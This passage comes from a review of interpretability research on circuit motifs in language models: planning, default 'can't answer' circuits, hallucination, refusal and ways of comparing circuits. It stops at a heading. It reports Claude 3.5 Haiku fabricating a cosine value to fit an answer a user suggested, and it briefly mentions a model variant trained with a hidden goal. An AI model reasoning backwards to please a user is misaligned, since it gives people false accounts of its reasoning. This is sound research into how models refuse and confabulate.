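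The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word of the line, so the steering could produce the new rhyme even if the model had not prepared for it earlier in the line. This makes slight preparation hard to detect. Maar and colleagues could detect slight preparation, but some of the effect they measured may come from theme rather than rhyme. Lines that end in "night" or "light" probably share subjects, and a vector averaged over such lines could encode the subject as well as the sound.

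They agree more closely on timing. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line but affect the output only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. In four examples, copying the activity of these two heads from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Steering changed the end of one line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". These open models may be best described as preparing a closing phrase. For Haiku, the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" suggests that the plan affects most of the line.

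### Smaller models and the line break

According to Lindsey and colleagues, earlier work had found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead. Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (August 2025), and the model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for units that promote a later token. Suppressing such a unit early also had to change the next token, change at least one word on the way to the later token, and remove the later token from the output. No unit met these criteria. The units that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, so on this evidence the model improvised.

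*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not match it. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, steering worked only at or next to the final token. Random features also had their largest effect there, so a peak at one position isn't enough to show where a plan is. The Haiku result is more striking because its peak came several words before the rhyme.

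The features in that experiment might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also ran a test that needs no features. He wrote pairs of poems that differ only in the word ending the third line, and copied the model's state at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other. Gemma 2 2B then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could explain. The two states differed, so the line break held some information about the preceding word, but the model did not detectably use it to choose the rhyme.

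This is strong evidence against a plan at the line break in that model. It doesn't exclude a plan elsewhere, because the copying left the last word of the third line untouched and the model could still read the rhyme from there. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, whereas steering at the preceding word worked in all their models. An analyst looking for planning should therefore not require the relevant features to be on a line break.

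The trend with size is plausible but rests on few comparisons. Hanna and Ameisen studied a single model family, and differences in transcoder quality could account for some of the trend. The two suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they exhaust simpler ways to improve their predictions. If so, a model may plan for common cases such as "an" long before it plans for couplets.

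### Code, questions and prose

Code is a natural place to look for planning because an early bracket or comma often makes sense only given what follows. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solved. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled. Some of the 36 were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt or steering produced nonsense.

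In one planning case, the model has to sort pairs by their second element. After naming the list, it writes a comma and then an instruction containing the index 1. Suppressing the units that promote "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it failed the task. This fits planning well, since the comma is needed only if the instruction follows.

Another, less convincing case involves computing a tetrahedral number. The researchers trace the plan for a "2" in the formula to a first-layer unit that is active on the word "find" in the prompt. That word apparently comes before the description of what the function should find, so a model that reads from left to right would not yet have the information to determine which formula it needs. The unit may affect the answer for some other reason, but it can hardly represent a plan for this formula, and the labels may include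 other similar false positives.

Maar and colleagues also applied their method to questions with one-word answers, such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence than the feature experiments on "accountant", because the steering vector could have encoded the article as well as the noun. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that mattered for rhyme contributed little to the answers. If planning is a single motif, it involves different parts of the model on different tasks.

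For prose, Hanna and Ameisen amplified features that promote a particular rhyming word while models continued simple children's stories. Amplifying a "night" feature changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature produced phrases such as "recurring dream". The researchers counted a success only if the text contained the word, was coherent and had changed in a way that prepared for the word. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts succeeded. These experiments show that amplifying a feature can make a model write towards a word in prose, but they don't show that the model forms such goals by itself, because the researchers supplied the goal.

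### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues describe a second case in which something later in the text determines something earlier. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. In its written reasoning it gave the value as 0.8, which is exactly what makes the final answer 4. (The true value is about 0.76.)

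In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote the 8 in 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently led to the new one. In a comparison problem that needed only the square root of 64, which Haiku can compute, Haiku always reached the correct answer, whatever the user suggested. The graph doesn't explain why the model relied on the suggested answer, because that depends on attention.

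Lindsey and colleagues group this case with the poem as working backwards from a goal. The two share part of their structure, since in both a representation of a later item causes the model to output an earlier one that suits it. The arithmetic case shows this more clearly because 0.8 leads to 4 by exact calculation, while "like a" could lead to any number of animals.

However, the poem includes a step that the arithmetic lacks. Haiku had to come up with "rabbit" and "habit" itself, from a sound and a subject, and keep them available while it wrote the line. In the arithmetic case, the user supplied the goal, and the model could read it in the prompt throughout. The criteria of Nainani and colleagues would leave such a case unlabelled because the prompt contains the goal. It seems best to list selecting a later word in advance and fitting an earlier token to a goal as separate motifs. The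 poem contains both, and the arithmetic contains only the second.

Planning is hard to recognise from the graph of a single token. The graph for the digit 8 looks like ordinary division, and an analyst can tell only from the rest of the text that the number being divided is the final answer. The path from a job description through "accountant" to "an" has the same structure as the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but the model goes on to output "accountant", whereas it can answer "Austin" without outputting "Texas". An analyst therefore has to read what the model writes next to distinguish planning from a lookup through an intermediate fact.

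### Unselected text

Nobody has measured how often models plan on unselected prompts. The figure of one half applies to poems that Lindsey and colleagues chose to examine, and the 10% in children's stories describes the effect of steering. The Python problems come closest, because a fixed rule determined which ones to include. If the labels are correct, the model planned on at least 13 of the 60 problems (22%), and on as many as 82% if it also planned on all the unlabelled ones. This range covers only problems that one small model could solve.

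Patel and colleagues found only one suggestion of planning in their thousand graphs, river features before "Fork" in a Wikipedia passage, and no intervention supports it. Planning one word ahead may well be common, since "an" appears throughout English text and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. But a model can also write "an" first and then pick a word that fits. An analyst could distinguish these possibilities by sampling occurrences of "an" at random from ordinary text, suppressing any features for the following word, and recording how often the article changes.

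## A default response that evidence suppresses

Lookups and plans depend mostly on features that activate other features, but in a default circuit the most important edges are negative. A response is active in some context unless evidence suppresses it. The best-studied example affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question or responds that it doesn't know.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

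When Haiku continues plain text that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". The name is made up, so this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The difference comes from fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which Haiku learned to reply as a character called the Assistant and to avoid guessing.

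Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of the apology and found two competing paths. Features related to sport promote the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and promotes the apology. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active where the Assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. Part of their input comes from "Assistant" features, which are active on all kinds of chat prompts. The rest comes from a group of "unknown name" features, which receive input from the tokens of the name and a general feature for first names. The "unknown name" label is based on the group's role in the graph, since judging by example texts alone, the group responds to surnames in general.

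The same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan gets the answer "Basketball". Here the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, so an ordinary graph of the output would not show what suppresses them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features. They found negative edges from features for Jordan and from "known answer" features, which are active when users ask questions Haiku can probably answer. The Jordan features also activate the "known answer" features, so they suppress the default both directly and through the "known answer" features.

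The researchers then changed one group of features at a time. The strengths in the table are multiples of the group's normal activation.

| Person in the question | Group changed | Strength | Likeliest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | Start of a refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | Chess, 51% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | Chess, 39% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20× | Chess, 88% |
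| Jordan | None | | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20× | Start of a refusal, 54% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", 91% together |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20× | Basketball, 99% |

All three interventions on the Batkin question ended the refusal and made Haiku guess, as expected from the circuit. The results for Jordan are mixed. Suppressing the "known answer" features should release the default response, and both of the groups they normally inhibit did become more active. But Haiku produced odd single words instead of its usual apology. "Underspecified" may be a way of declining within the user's one-word limit, but "Playoffs" is harder to explain.

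Amplifying the "unknown name" features did not produce a refusal for Jordan at any strength that could be used without breaking the model. One possible reason is that the Jordan and "known answer" features were still active and suppressed the "can't answer" group. Another concern is that most of these experiments needed 10 or 20 times the normal activation, whereas twice was enough to replace Texas with California in the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

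### What makes a response a default

A feature is active when its total input exceeds its threshold. Let c be the input that a response feature receives from the context, e the input it receives from evidence, and θ its threshold. The response is a default if

c > θ and e < 0.

The context is then enough to activate the response, and evidence can only weaken it. The response is triggered if

c < θ, e > 0 and c + e > θ.

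A triggered response stays inactive until evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response becomes active when its total input exceeds 2. A default response might receive 3 from the context, which is enough to activate it. If a known name then adds −4, the total falls to −1 and the response becomes inactive. A triggered response might receive only 1 from the context and become active when the evidence adds 4, for a total of 5.

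A model that declines to answer unless it recognises a name could decline exactly the same questions as one that declines only when it detects an unfamiliar name. To tell them apart, an analyst has to know which features are active and whether their edges are positive or negative.

For Haiku, the negative edges from the "known answer" features are good evidence that e < 0, but the evidence that c > θ is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues infer from the positive edges that the "can't answer" features are active by default on any chat prompt. But the "unknown name" features also contribute to the Batkin refusal, and suppressing them nearly eliminated it, so the input from the "Assistant" features may not be enough by itself. The experiment doesn't settle this, because a strength of −20 inhibits the "can't answer" features as well as removing the input that supported them. Setting the "unknown name"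 features to zero would be a cleaner test.

Many chat requests, such as one for a poem about rain, also don't ask for a fact or include a known name. If the "can't answer" features are active by default for these requests too, something else has to suppress them. Researchers could check this by tracing these features in a random sample of chats in which Haiku gave an answer, and recording whether anything inhibits them in each chat.

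Such a sample would also show how common the motif is. It could be part of almost every chat reply, but a survey that traces only output tokens would miss it. It should be rare in plain text, because Haiku just guesses there.

### A familiar name with an unknown answer

The circuit suppresses the default "I don't know" response when a name is familiar, even if the model lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

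For comparison, the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the Haiku study. Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with no active "known answer" features. When they activated those features at a strength of 5, Haiku described Batson as a researcher in areas like computer science but still declined to give a title. At a strength of 15, it called him an American author and invented a book, "The Batson Principle". This graded effect makes the account more convincing than a single change of answer would.

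On the Karpathy question, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and had negative edges to the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Suppressing these "known answer" features made both other groups more active, and at a strength of −10 Haiku declined to name a paper. Its reply still described Karpathy as the author of numerous influential papers, so the intervention seems to have changed whether Haiku attempted an answer without removing what it represented about him.

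Lindsey and colleagues describe the false citation as a misfire of the circuit. They leave open whether the circuit reflects deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on who or what the question mentions. The second reading fits the Karpathy case well. Recognising his name would be a useful sign that Haiku can answer many questions about him, but a poor sign that it can recall the title of one of his papers.

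Two later studies limit how far this explanation extends. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models prefer famous names in questions with two candidate scientists. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one (8.2% versus 13.5% in one GPT setting). The study attributes the errors to specific associations between people and things such as awards, institutions or fields. Such an association could explain why Haiku chose a deep learning paper for Karpathy, but not why it answered at all, which is the part the "known answer" features affect.

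*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared false answers on two sets of questions in Gemma 2 models and found different internal patterns. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the models' errors reflected weak control over misleading associations more than missing facts. A familiarity signal that activates by mistake would not explain those errors well. Researchers should therefore trace the features that normally produce a refusal before cataloguing a hallucination as an example of this motif.

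### Refusing a harmful request

Haiku also begins with "I apologize" when a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The graph suggests that this refusal belongs in a different category from the reply about Batkin, although the two seem similar.

Features for the two chemicals activate features for the dangers of mixing them. Together with features for the chat format, these activate a "harmful request" group, which activates a group for refusing, which in turn activates features that promote the word "I". All the main edges along this chain are positive. Haiku will write an advertisement for either chemical alone, so the chat format isn't enough to produce a refusal. In the terms above, c < θ and e > 0, so evidence produces the refusal, which is not a default here.

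Interventions support this reading. Lindsey and colleagues and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) both found that refusals of harmful requests depend on the presence of an internal signal, and the second study brought refusal back by restoring that signal.

The pattern extends beyond one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Across prompts, features for particular harms, such as blackmail or assassination, have positive connections to the general "harmful request" features. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a similar arrangement in an open model. On a prompt about hugging, the feature with the most influence on refusal was one for sexual content. This looks like a false alarm, which is the kind of error to expect if such features trigger refusal. If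 refusal were a default, the expected error would be that it stayed active because nothing in the prompt suppressed it.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a matching order of processing in Gemma 2 9B. The relevant features in an early layer concern content, such as chemical reactions or step-by-step guides, and those in a late layer concern apologies and warnings.

The inhibition in the bleach graph is elsewhere. The "Assistant" and refusal features inhibit a group of features that promote warning the user. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the chat format, Haiku opened with a warning in capital letters not to mix the two chemicals. They suspect that fine-tuning favoured the standard apology so strongly that it holds back an otherwise appropriate warning. The warning also depends on the features for danger, so it isn't a default response either.

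Work published in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, describes a similar case. When a harmful intention precedes a multiple-choice question, a "refuse and redirect" feature reduces the model's attention to the correct option, and the model often chooses a wrong one. Here detected harm activates a feature that then inhibits something else, so a negative edge alone is not enough to identify a default response.

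The table sets out the signs for all four behaviours in Haiku.

| Behaviour | On by default? | What inhibits it | What excites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition: treating a name as unfamiliar | Apparently, whenever a name appears | Features for a known person and "known entity" features | Tokens of the name and a general feature for first names |
| Professing ignorance | Apparently, in chats | "Known answer" features and features for a known person | "Assistant" and "unknown name" features |
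| Hallucinating an answer | In plain text, but not in chats | "Can't answer" features | Features for the topic, with "known answer" features helping by suppressing the inhibitor |
| Refusing a harmful request | No | No inhibitor identified in the graph | Features for a specific danger, together with features for the chat format |

The first three rows describe parts of one circuit. A hallucinated answer appears in a chat when something wrongly suppresses the default "I don't know" response, so treating the hallucination and the default response as separate motifs would count the same inhibition twice. The fourth row describes a different structure.

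Still, refusing harm and professing ignorance both depend on the chat format, can begin with the same words, and seem to result from fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they trained transcoders only on the kind of text used before fine-tuning. They suggest that Haiku first learned about many separate harms, and that fine-tuning then connected these to a general category of harmful requests. Both circuits could be described coarsely as one response overriding another, so any claim that they are the same must specify the level of description.

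The difference between a default refusal and a triggered one matters most when the model misses relevant evidence, as it can on unfamiliar input. A default circuit may then refuse a question the model should answer, while a triggered circuit may fail to refuse one it should decline. A catalogue that merged the two circuits because they produce the same apology would hide this difference.

### Evidence from earlier and other models

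*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 before anyone traced it in Haiku. The team used sparse autoencoders, which produce features much as transcoders do but reproduce a layer's activations instead of an MLP's output. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and they excluded the cases in between.

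For each feature and each type of entity t, they calculated a separation score,

s(t) = (share of known entities on which the feature is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active),

and chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. Reversing the subtraction gave the best feature for unknown entities. Requiring a high score on every type guards against a feature that only recognises, say, famous athletes. The feature for unknown entities is active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and also on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

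They then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the model refuse to answer nearly all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while amplifying the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. Amplification added vectors about twice as large as the activations they modified, so these were strong interventions too. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results.

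This is solid evidence that models represent whether a name is familiar and that the representation affects refusal, but it is less clear evidence that refusal is the default. If refusal were on until familiarity suppressed it, amplifying the "known" feature should have reduced refusals substantially. In Gemma, the "unknown" feature had most of the effect, which looks more like a trigger for refusal. But that feature could be active by default for every name until recognition suppresses it, as the "unknown name" group seems to be in Haiku. The experiments don't measure edges between features, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

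One result conflicts more directly with the findings on Haiku. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player, while the corresponding experiment on Haiku left "Basketball" at 99%. Attention may explain the discrepancy. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature reduces certain heads' attention to the name. These heads normally retrieve facts about the entity, so the model has less information to answer with. An intervention that keeps attention patterns fixed, as many experiments with transcoder features do, would prevent this effect.

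The features came from the base model, before fine-tuning, yet they affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. So the recognition of names and the response to unfamiliar ones may have separate origins. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, supports this distinction. It describes a test of the base version of Gemma 2 2B on unfinished sentences. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan, but its top guess for Batkin was "golf", at only 12.1%. It was much less certain about the unfamiliar name but still guessed, as Haiku did on plain text.

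If fine-tuning sets the default, different models could have different defaults. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default to Haiku and attempts an answer unless something marks the question as unanswerable. On 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused a question about an obscure earlier fact, though it got most of those wrong.

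Kazei also searched 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder. One feature, which promotes the usual opening of a refusal, was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. No comparable feature marked the wrong answers as a group. This fits the idea that a wrong answer in Qwen is an ordinary attempt to answer without the necessary fact. However, the search covered only one set of features, which came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

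Three models in the study had nearly the same overall accuracy but declined at very different rates. Of the questions about later events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5%, Qwen declined about a third, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. Kazei groups Llama with Haiku and Gemma as models that decline by default. The high rate alone doesn't show this, because a sensitive trigger that responds to recent dates would also produce it. Confirming the reversal would require tracing the inputs to the refusal features in each model and comparing their signs.

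Kazei's interventions also show that a reply can open like a refusal and still answer the question. In a sample of 30 questions that Qwen had originally got wrong, a strong push towards refusal made every reply open with refusal language, but only 9 of the full replies were refusals, and the other 21 went on to give an answer. The percentages for Haiku in the Jordan and Batkin experiments describe the first token, so the 54% for the start of a refusal may overstate how often Haiku would have declined. The first token is even less reliable for models that write out their reasoning before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such models and found that the written reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

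The closest match to the Haiku circuit comes from an unrelated task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the original prompt and nothing injected, the model never claimed to detect one. The researchers found "gate" features that promote the answer "No". When they injected a concept, "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers suppressed the gates, and the model sometimes reported the injection.

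Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates, much as features for a particular person act on general "can't answer" features in Haiku. The default also depends on training. The base model claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about the same rate as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, false claims remained frequent after training on example replies. They fell to almost zero after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

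This circuit is probably the best evidence that the motif recurs, because the task and the model both differ from the original case and the suppressed response isn't about factual knowledge. It isn't a fully independent replication, since Anthropic researchers took part in both studies. The evidence that suppresses the default is also artificial, because researchers injected a concept that an ordinary prompt would not contain. The circuit shows that the arrangement can serve another purpose, but it is weak evidence of how often models use it on ordinary text.

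### Suppression without a default

Other parts of language models also suppress likely outputs, which resembles this motif but may not be an example of it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small with one main role across the whole range of training text. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head makes that token less likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It improves the model's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match how often it is right.

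The prediction itself helps activate the head that opposes it, so the head limits overconfident copying. This doesn't meet the criterion above for a default circuit, in which the inhibitor should depend on evidence against the response, such as a known name, and stay inactive when that evidence is missing.

The head can make an intervention change the output less than expected. If a researcher removes the component that was promoting a copied word, the head has nothing left to suppress, so its suppression disappears too. Copy suppression explained 39% of this kind of compensation on one narrow task. Similar compensation might be one reason the experiments on Haiku needed such strong interventions, but nobody has shown this.

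The late features in Haiku that reduce confidence are harder to classify. Besides the feature that lowers the probability of "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues found one in the rhyming couplet that lowers the probability of "rabbit" just before the model writes it, but raises that of the fragments "ra" and "bit". This feature may therefore partly move probability between ways of writing the same word, which would have little to do with confidence in the answer. Testing this would require comparing the total probability of every way to spell "rabbit" with and without the feature.

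Individual neurons can have a related effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies "token frequency" neurons, which change how far a model's output is from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. The output tends to be closer to those frequencies when the model is less confident, and they are a sensible fallback when it has no information about what comes next. However, a useful entry for this motif has to name a specific response and the features that suppress it. If token frequencies counted as a default and the words of the prompt as evidence against it, almost every prediction would be an instance of the motif, and the category would be of little use to an analyst.

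Some features are active in nearly every chat but don't meet the definition's other requirement, that evidence suppresses them. In the variant of Haiku with a hidden goal, features related to that goal receive input directly from the features for the chat format. Two of the five goal features that the researchers measured were active in every chat they checked, but the study doesn't report any evidence that normally switches them off. Arithmetic features that promote their result unless more steps follow are a better candidate, although the suppression in that graph is weak.

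Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuits for known and unknown names might feed into the neurons that regulate confidence. If so, the same familiarity signal could affect both whether Haiku answers and how certain its output is. Tracing the inputs to those neurons for the Jordan, Batkin and Karpathy prompts would test this directly.

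## Deciding when two subgraphs are the same motif

Anyone who counts motifs has to decide many times whether two subgraphs are the same, and needs an explicit rule for doing so. For example, the graphs for the capitals of the states containing Dallas and Oakland look like one computation, even though they lead to different words. Haiku can use the same opening words to apologize for not knowing Michael Batkin's sport and to refuse to write an advertisement for using bleach with ammonia, but these responses seem to come from different circuits. Several reasonable rules exist for such cases, and they give different counts.

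### Schemas and instances

Philosophers of biology have studied a similar problem. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) distinguish particular mechanisms from mechanism schemas, which are abstract descriptions that researchers can fill in with known parts and activities. James Watson's diagram, in which DNA leads to RNA and RNA leads to protein, is an example. One way to make a schema is to take a single case and replace its constants with variables, so that a particular DNA sequence becomes any DNA sequence.

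In these terms, the Dallas graph is an instance of the schema we get by replacing Dallas, Texas and Austin with a city, its state and that state's capital. The Oakland graph is another instance of that schema. A more abstract schema, made up of an item, a related item and a fact about the related item, would also cover a fictional character, the book the character appears in and the book's author.

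*Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions* criticises this account for failing to distinguish particular causal relations from relations between types. It proposes that a mechanism is an abstraction, modelled on a directed graph, that relates types of entity and activity. Motifs fit this description well because they replace the nodes of an attribution graph, which are features active on one prompt, with roles that different features can fill.

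Machamer and colleagues also warn against confusing abstraction with scope. Watson's schema covers most protein synthesis in most species. The schema for some RNA viruses, in which RNA leads directly to protein, is just as abstract but covers far fewer cases. People compiling a catalogue of motifs can choose how abstract each entry is, but they have to survey prompts to find out how many the entry covers.

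Machamer and colleagues call a schema with missing steps a sketch. Some catalogue entries will be sketches because attribution graphs leave out how attention patterns arise. For example, when Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, the antonym features seem to act on the features for "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show. Two sketches can therefore match in every step the graphs show but differ in the steps they leave out.

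The five criteria below run roughly from strictest to loosest. They aren't strictly nested, because a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Two graphs can have the same shape even when the circuits they represent respond differently to an intervention.

### The same features and edges

The strictest criterion requires two subgraphs to contain the same features joined by the same edges. If E_A and E_B are their sets of edges, ignoring token positions, the Jaccard similarity is

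J(A, B) = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|,

which is the number of edges found in both subgraphs divided by the number found in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Edges overlap less than features do. Birardi and Paulo's graphs for state capitals shared 54% of their combined features in early layers. If two such graphs are the same size, each shares 70% of its features with the other. If edges are also spread evenly, only about 49% of each graph's edges connect two shared features, so the graphs can share at most about 32% of their combined edges.

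Pruning, like feature splitting, can hide a match between two subgraphs. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The shared portion is therefore 74% or 37%, depending on whether the analyst counts active features or only those that remain after pruning.

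Overlap can also be misleadingly high. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared attribution graphs for two related concepts, truthfulness and reasoning, and found them largely disjoint. The small overlap in early layers probably came from features for syntax or other general properties of text. An analyst should therefore compare each overlap with the overlap between unrelated prompts.

Similarities are also hard to compare across tracing methods. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied three methods to the same prompts. The edge overlap between the two gradient-based methods was about ten times the overlap between either of them and the third method. Even the lower overlap was 6.6 to 24.5 times a threshold that random permutations exceed only 1% of the time.

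Whether two circuits appear to match can depend on how tied scores are handled. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model and one with most of its weights set to zero. The two models' ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to a random baseline.

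A more basic problem is that overlap poorly predicts whether one circuit can replace another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four standard tasks and extracted a circuit from each variant. They then removed everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's behaviour on another variant remained.

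| Does each circuit work on the other's variant? | Pairs | Median edge similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

The medians are so close that no similarity cut-off would reliably distinguish pairs that transfer both ways from pairs that transfer one way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found similarly small differences in Pythia models. Circuits from the same band of inputs overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the gap in Jaccard similarity was at most 0.042 for any component type.

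### The same labels

A looser criterion compares the labels of supernodes instead of the features inside them. It uses the same formula, with sets of labels in place of sets of edges. Ideally, two people label each graph independently, using a fixed vocabulary and without knowing which graphs the researchers will compare.

Labels that are too specific hide matches, since "say Austin" and "say Sacramento" count as different even when they play the same role. But if the vocabulary consists only of "input", "concept" and "output", nearly every graph matches every other. An analyst can check for this by pairing graphs at random. If the random pairs match about as often as the proposed ones, the vocabulary is too vague.

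A precise label can still cover two roles. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, the features for "4 + 5" push towards saying "9" but also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The analyst needs the edges to tell whether the sum is the answer or a step towards it, because the label "4 + 5" fits both roles.

### The same shape and signs

Under this criterion, the contents can differ as long as the arrangement is the same. Two subgraphs match if some one-to-one mapping φ from the supernodes of A to those of B satisfies

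sign A(u→v) = sign B(φ(u)→φ(v))

for every pair of supernodes u and v. The sign is + or − for an edge and 0 where there is none, and φ has to map inputs to inputs and outputs to outputs. Six supernodes allow at most 720 mappings, so software can try them all.

A match between small graphs is weak evidence that they are the same motif. If k supernodes have a fixed order from input to output, there are k(k − 1)/2 possible forward edges, and each can be positive, negative or absent. That gives 27 possible patterns for three supernodes, 729 for four and more than 14 million for six. Two unrelated computations with three steps could easily share a pattern, whether or not that pattern occurs more often than chance would predict.

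It is also easy to miss a shared motif, because an exact match fails if pruning removes one weak edge from only one of the graphs. It helps to prune and group both graphs by the same rules, and to report how many edges would have to change for them to match. Graphs omit suppressed features, so the analyst also has to trace a contrasting prompt on which the response does not occur.

### The same response to interventions

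Graphs with the same shape make the same predictions about interventions, and researchers can test those predictions in the original model. For each supernode i, they reduce its activation by the same proportion in both cases and record the relative change in every other supernode j:

R(i→j) = (activation of j after − activation of j before) / activation of j before.

If j was inactive before, they record whether it becomes active. For the output, they record the change in its logit. They then match the roles and calculate the correlation between the two tables of R.

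The multilingual circuit is a good example of a matched response. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then answered all three prompts with a synonym of "small" in the prompt's own language. The swap began to work at about the same strength in each, roughly four times normal.

Two instances of one mechanism can respond differently to a swap if the model gave their answers different probabilities beforehand. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps between states, success depended largely on the target state. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, probably because the model gives their capitals a low probability to begin with. Dallas and a city in Nevada might therefore fail this test as a pair even if the model looks up both capitals in the same way.

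The experimental method can also make two circuits appear to match. In their experiments on Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues held activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer. Effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction, so two circuits can appear to respond alike there regardless of how the original model behaves. The model's actual output is better evidence, and so are experiments that let attention change, such as Birardi and Paulo's.

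### The same algorithm

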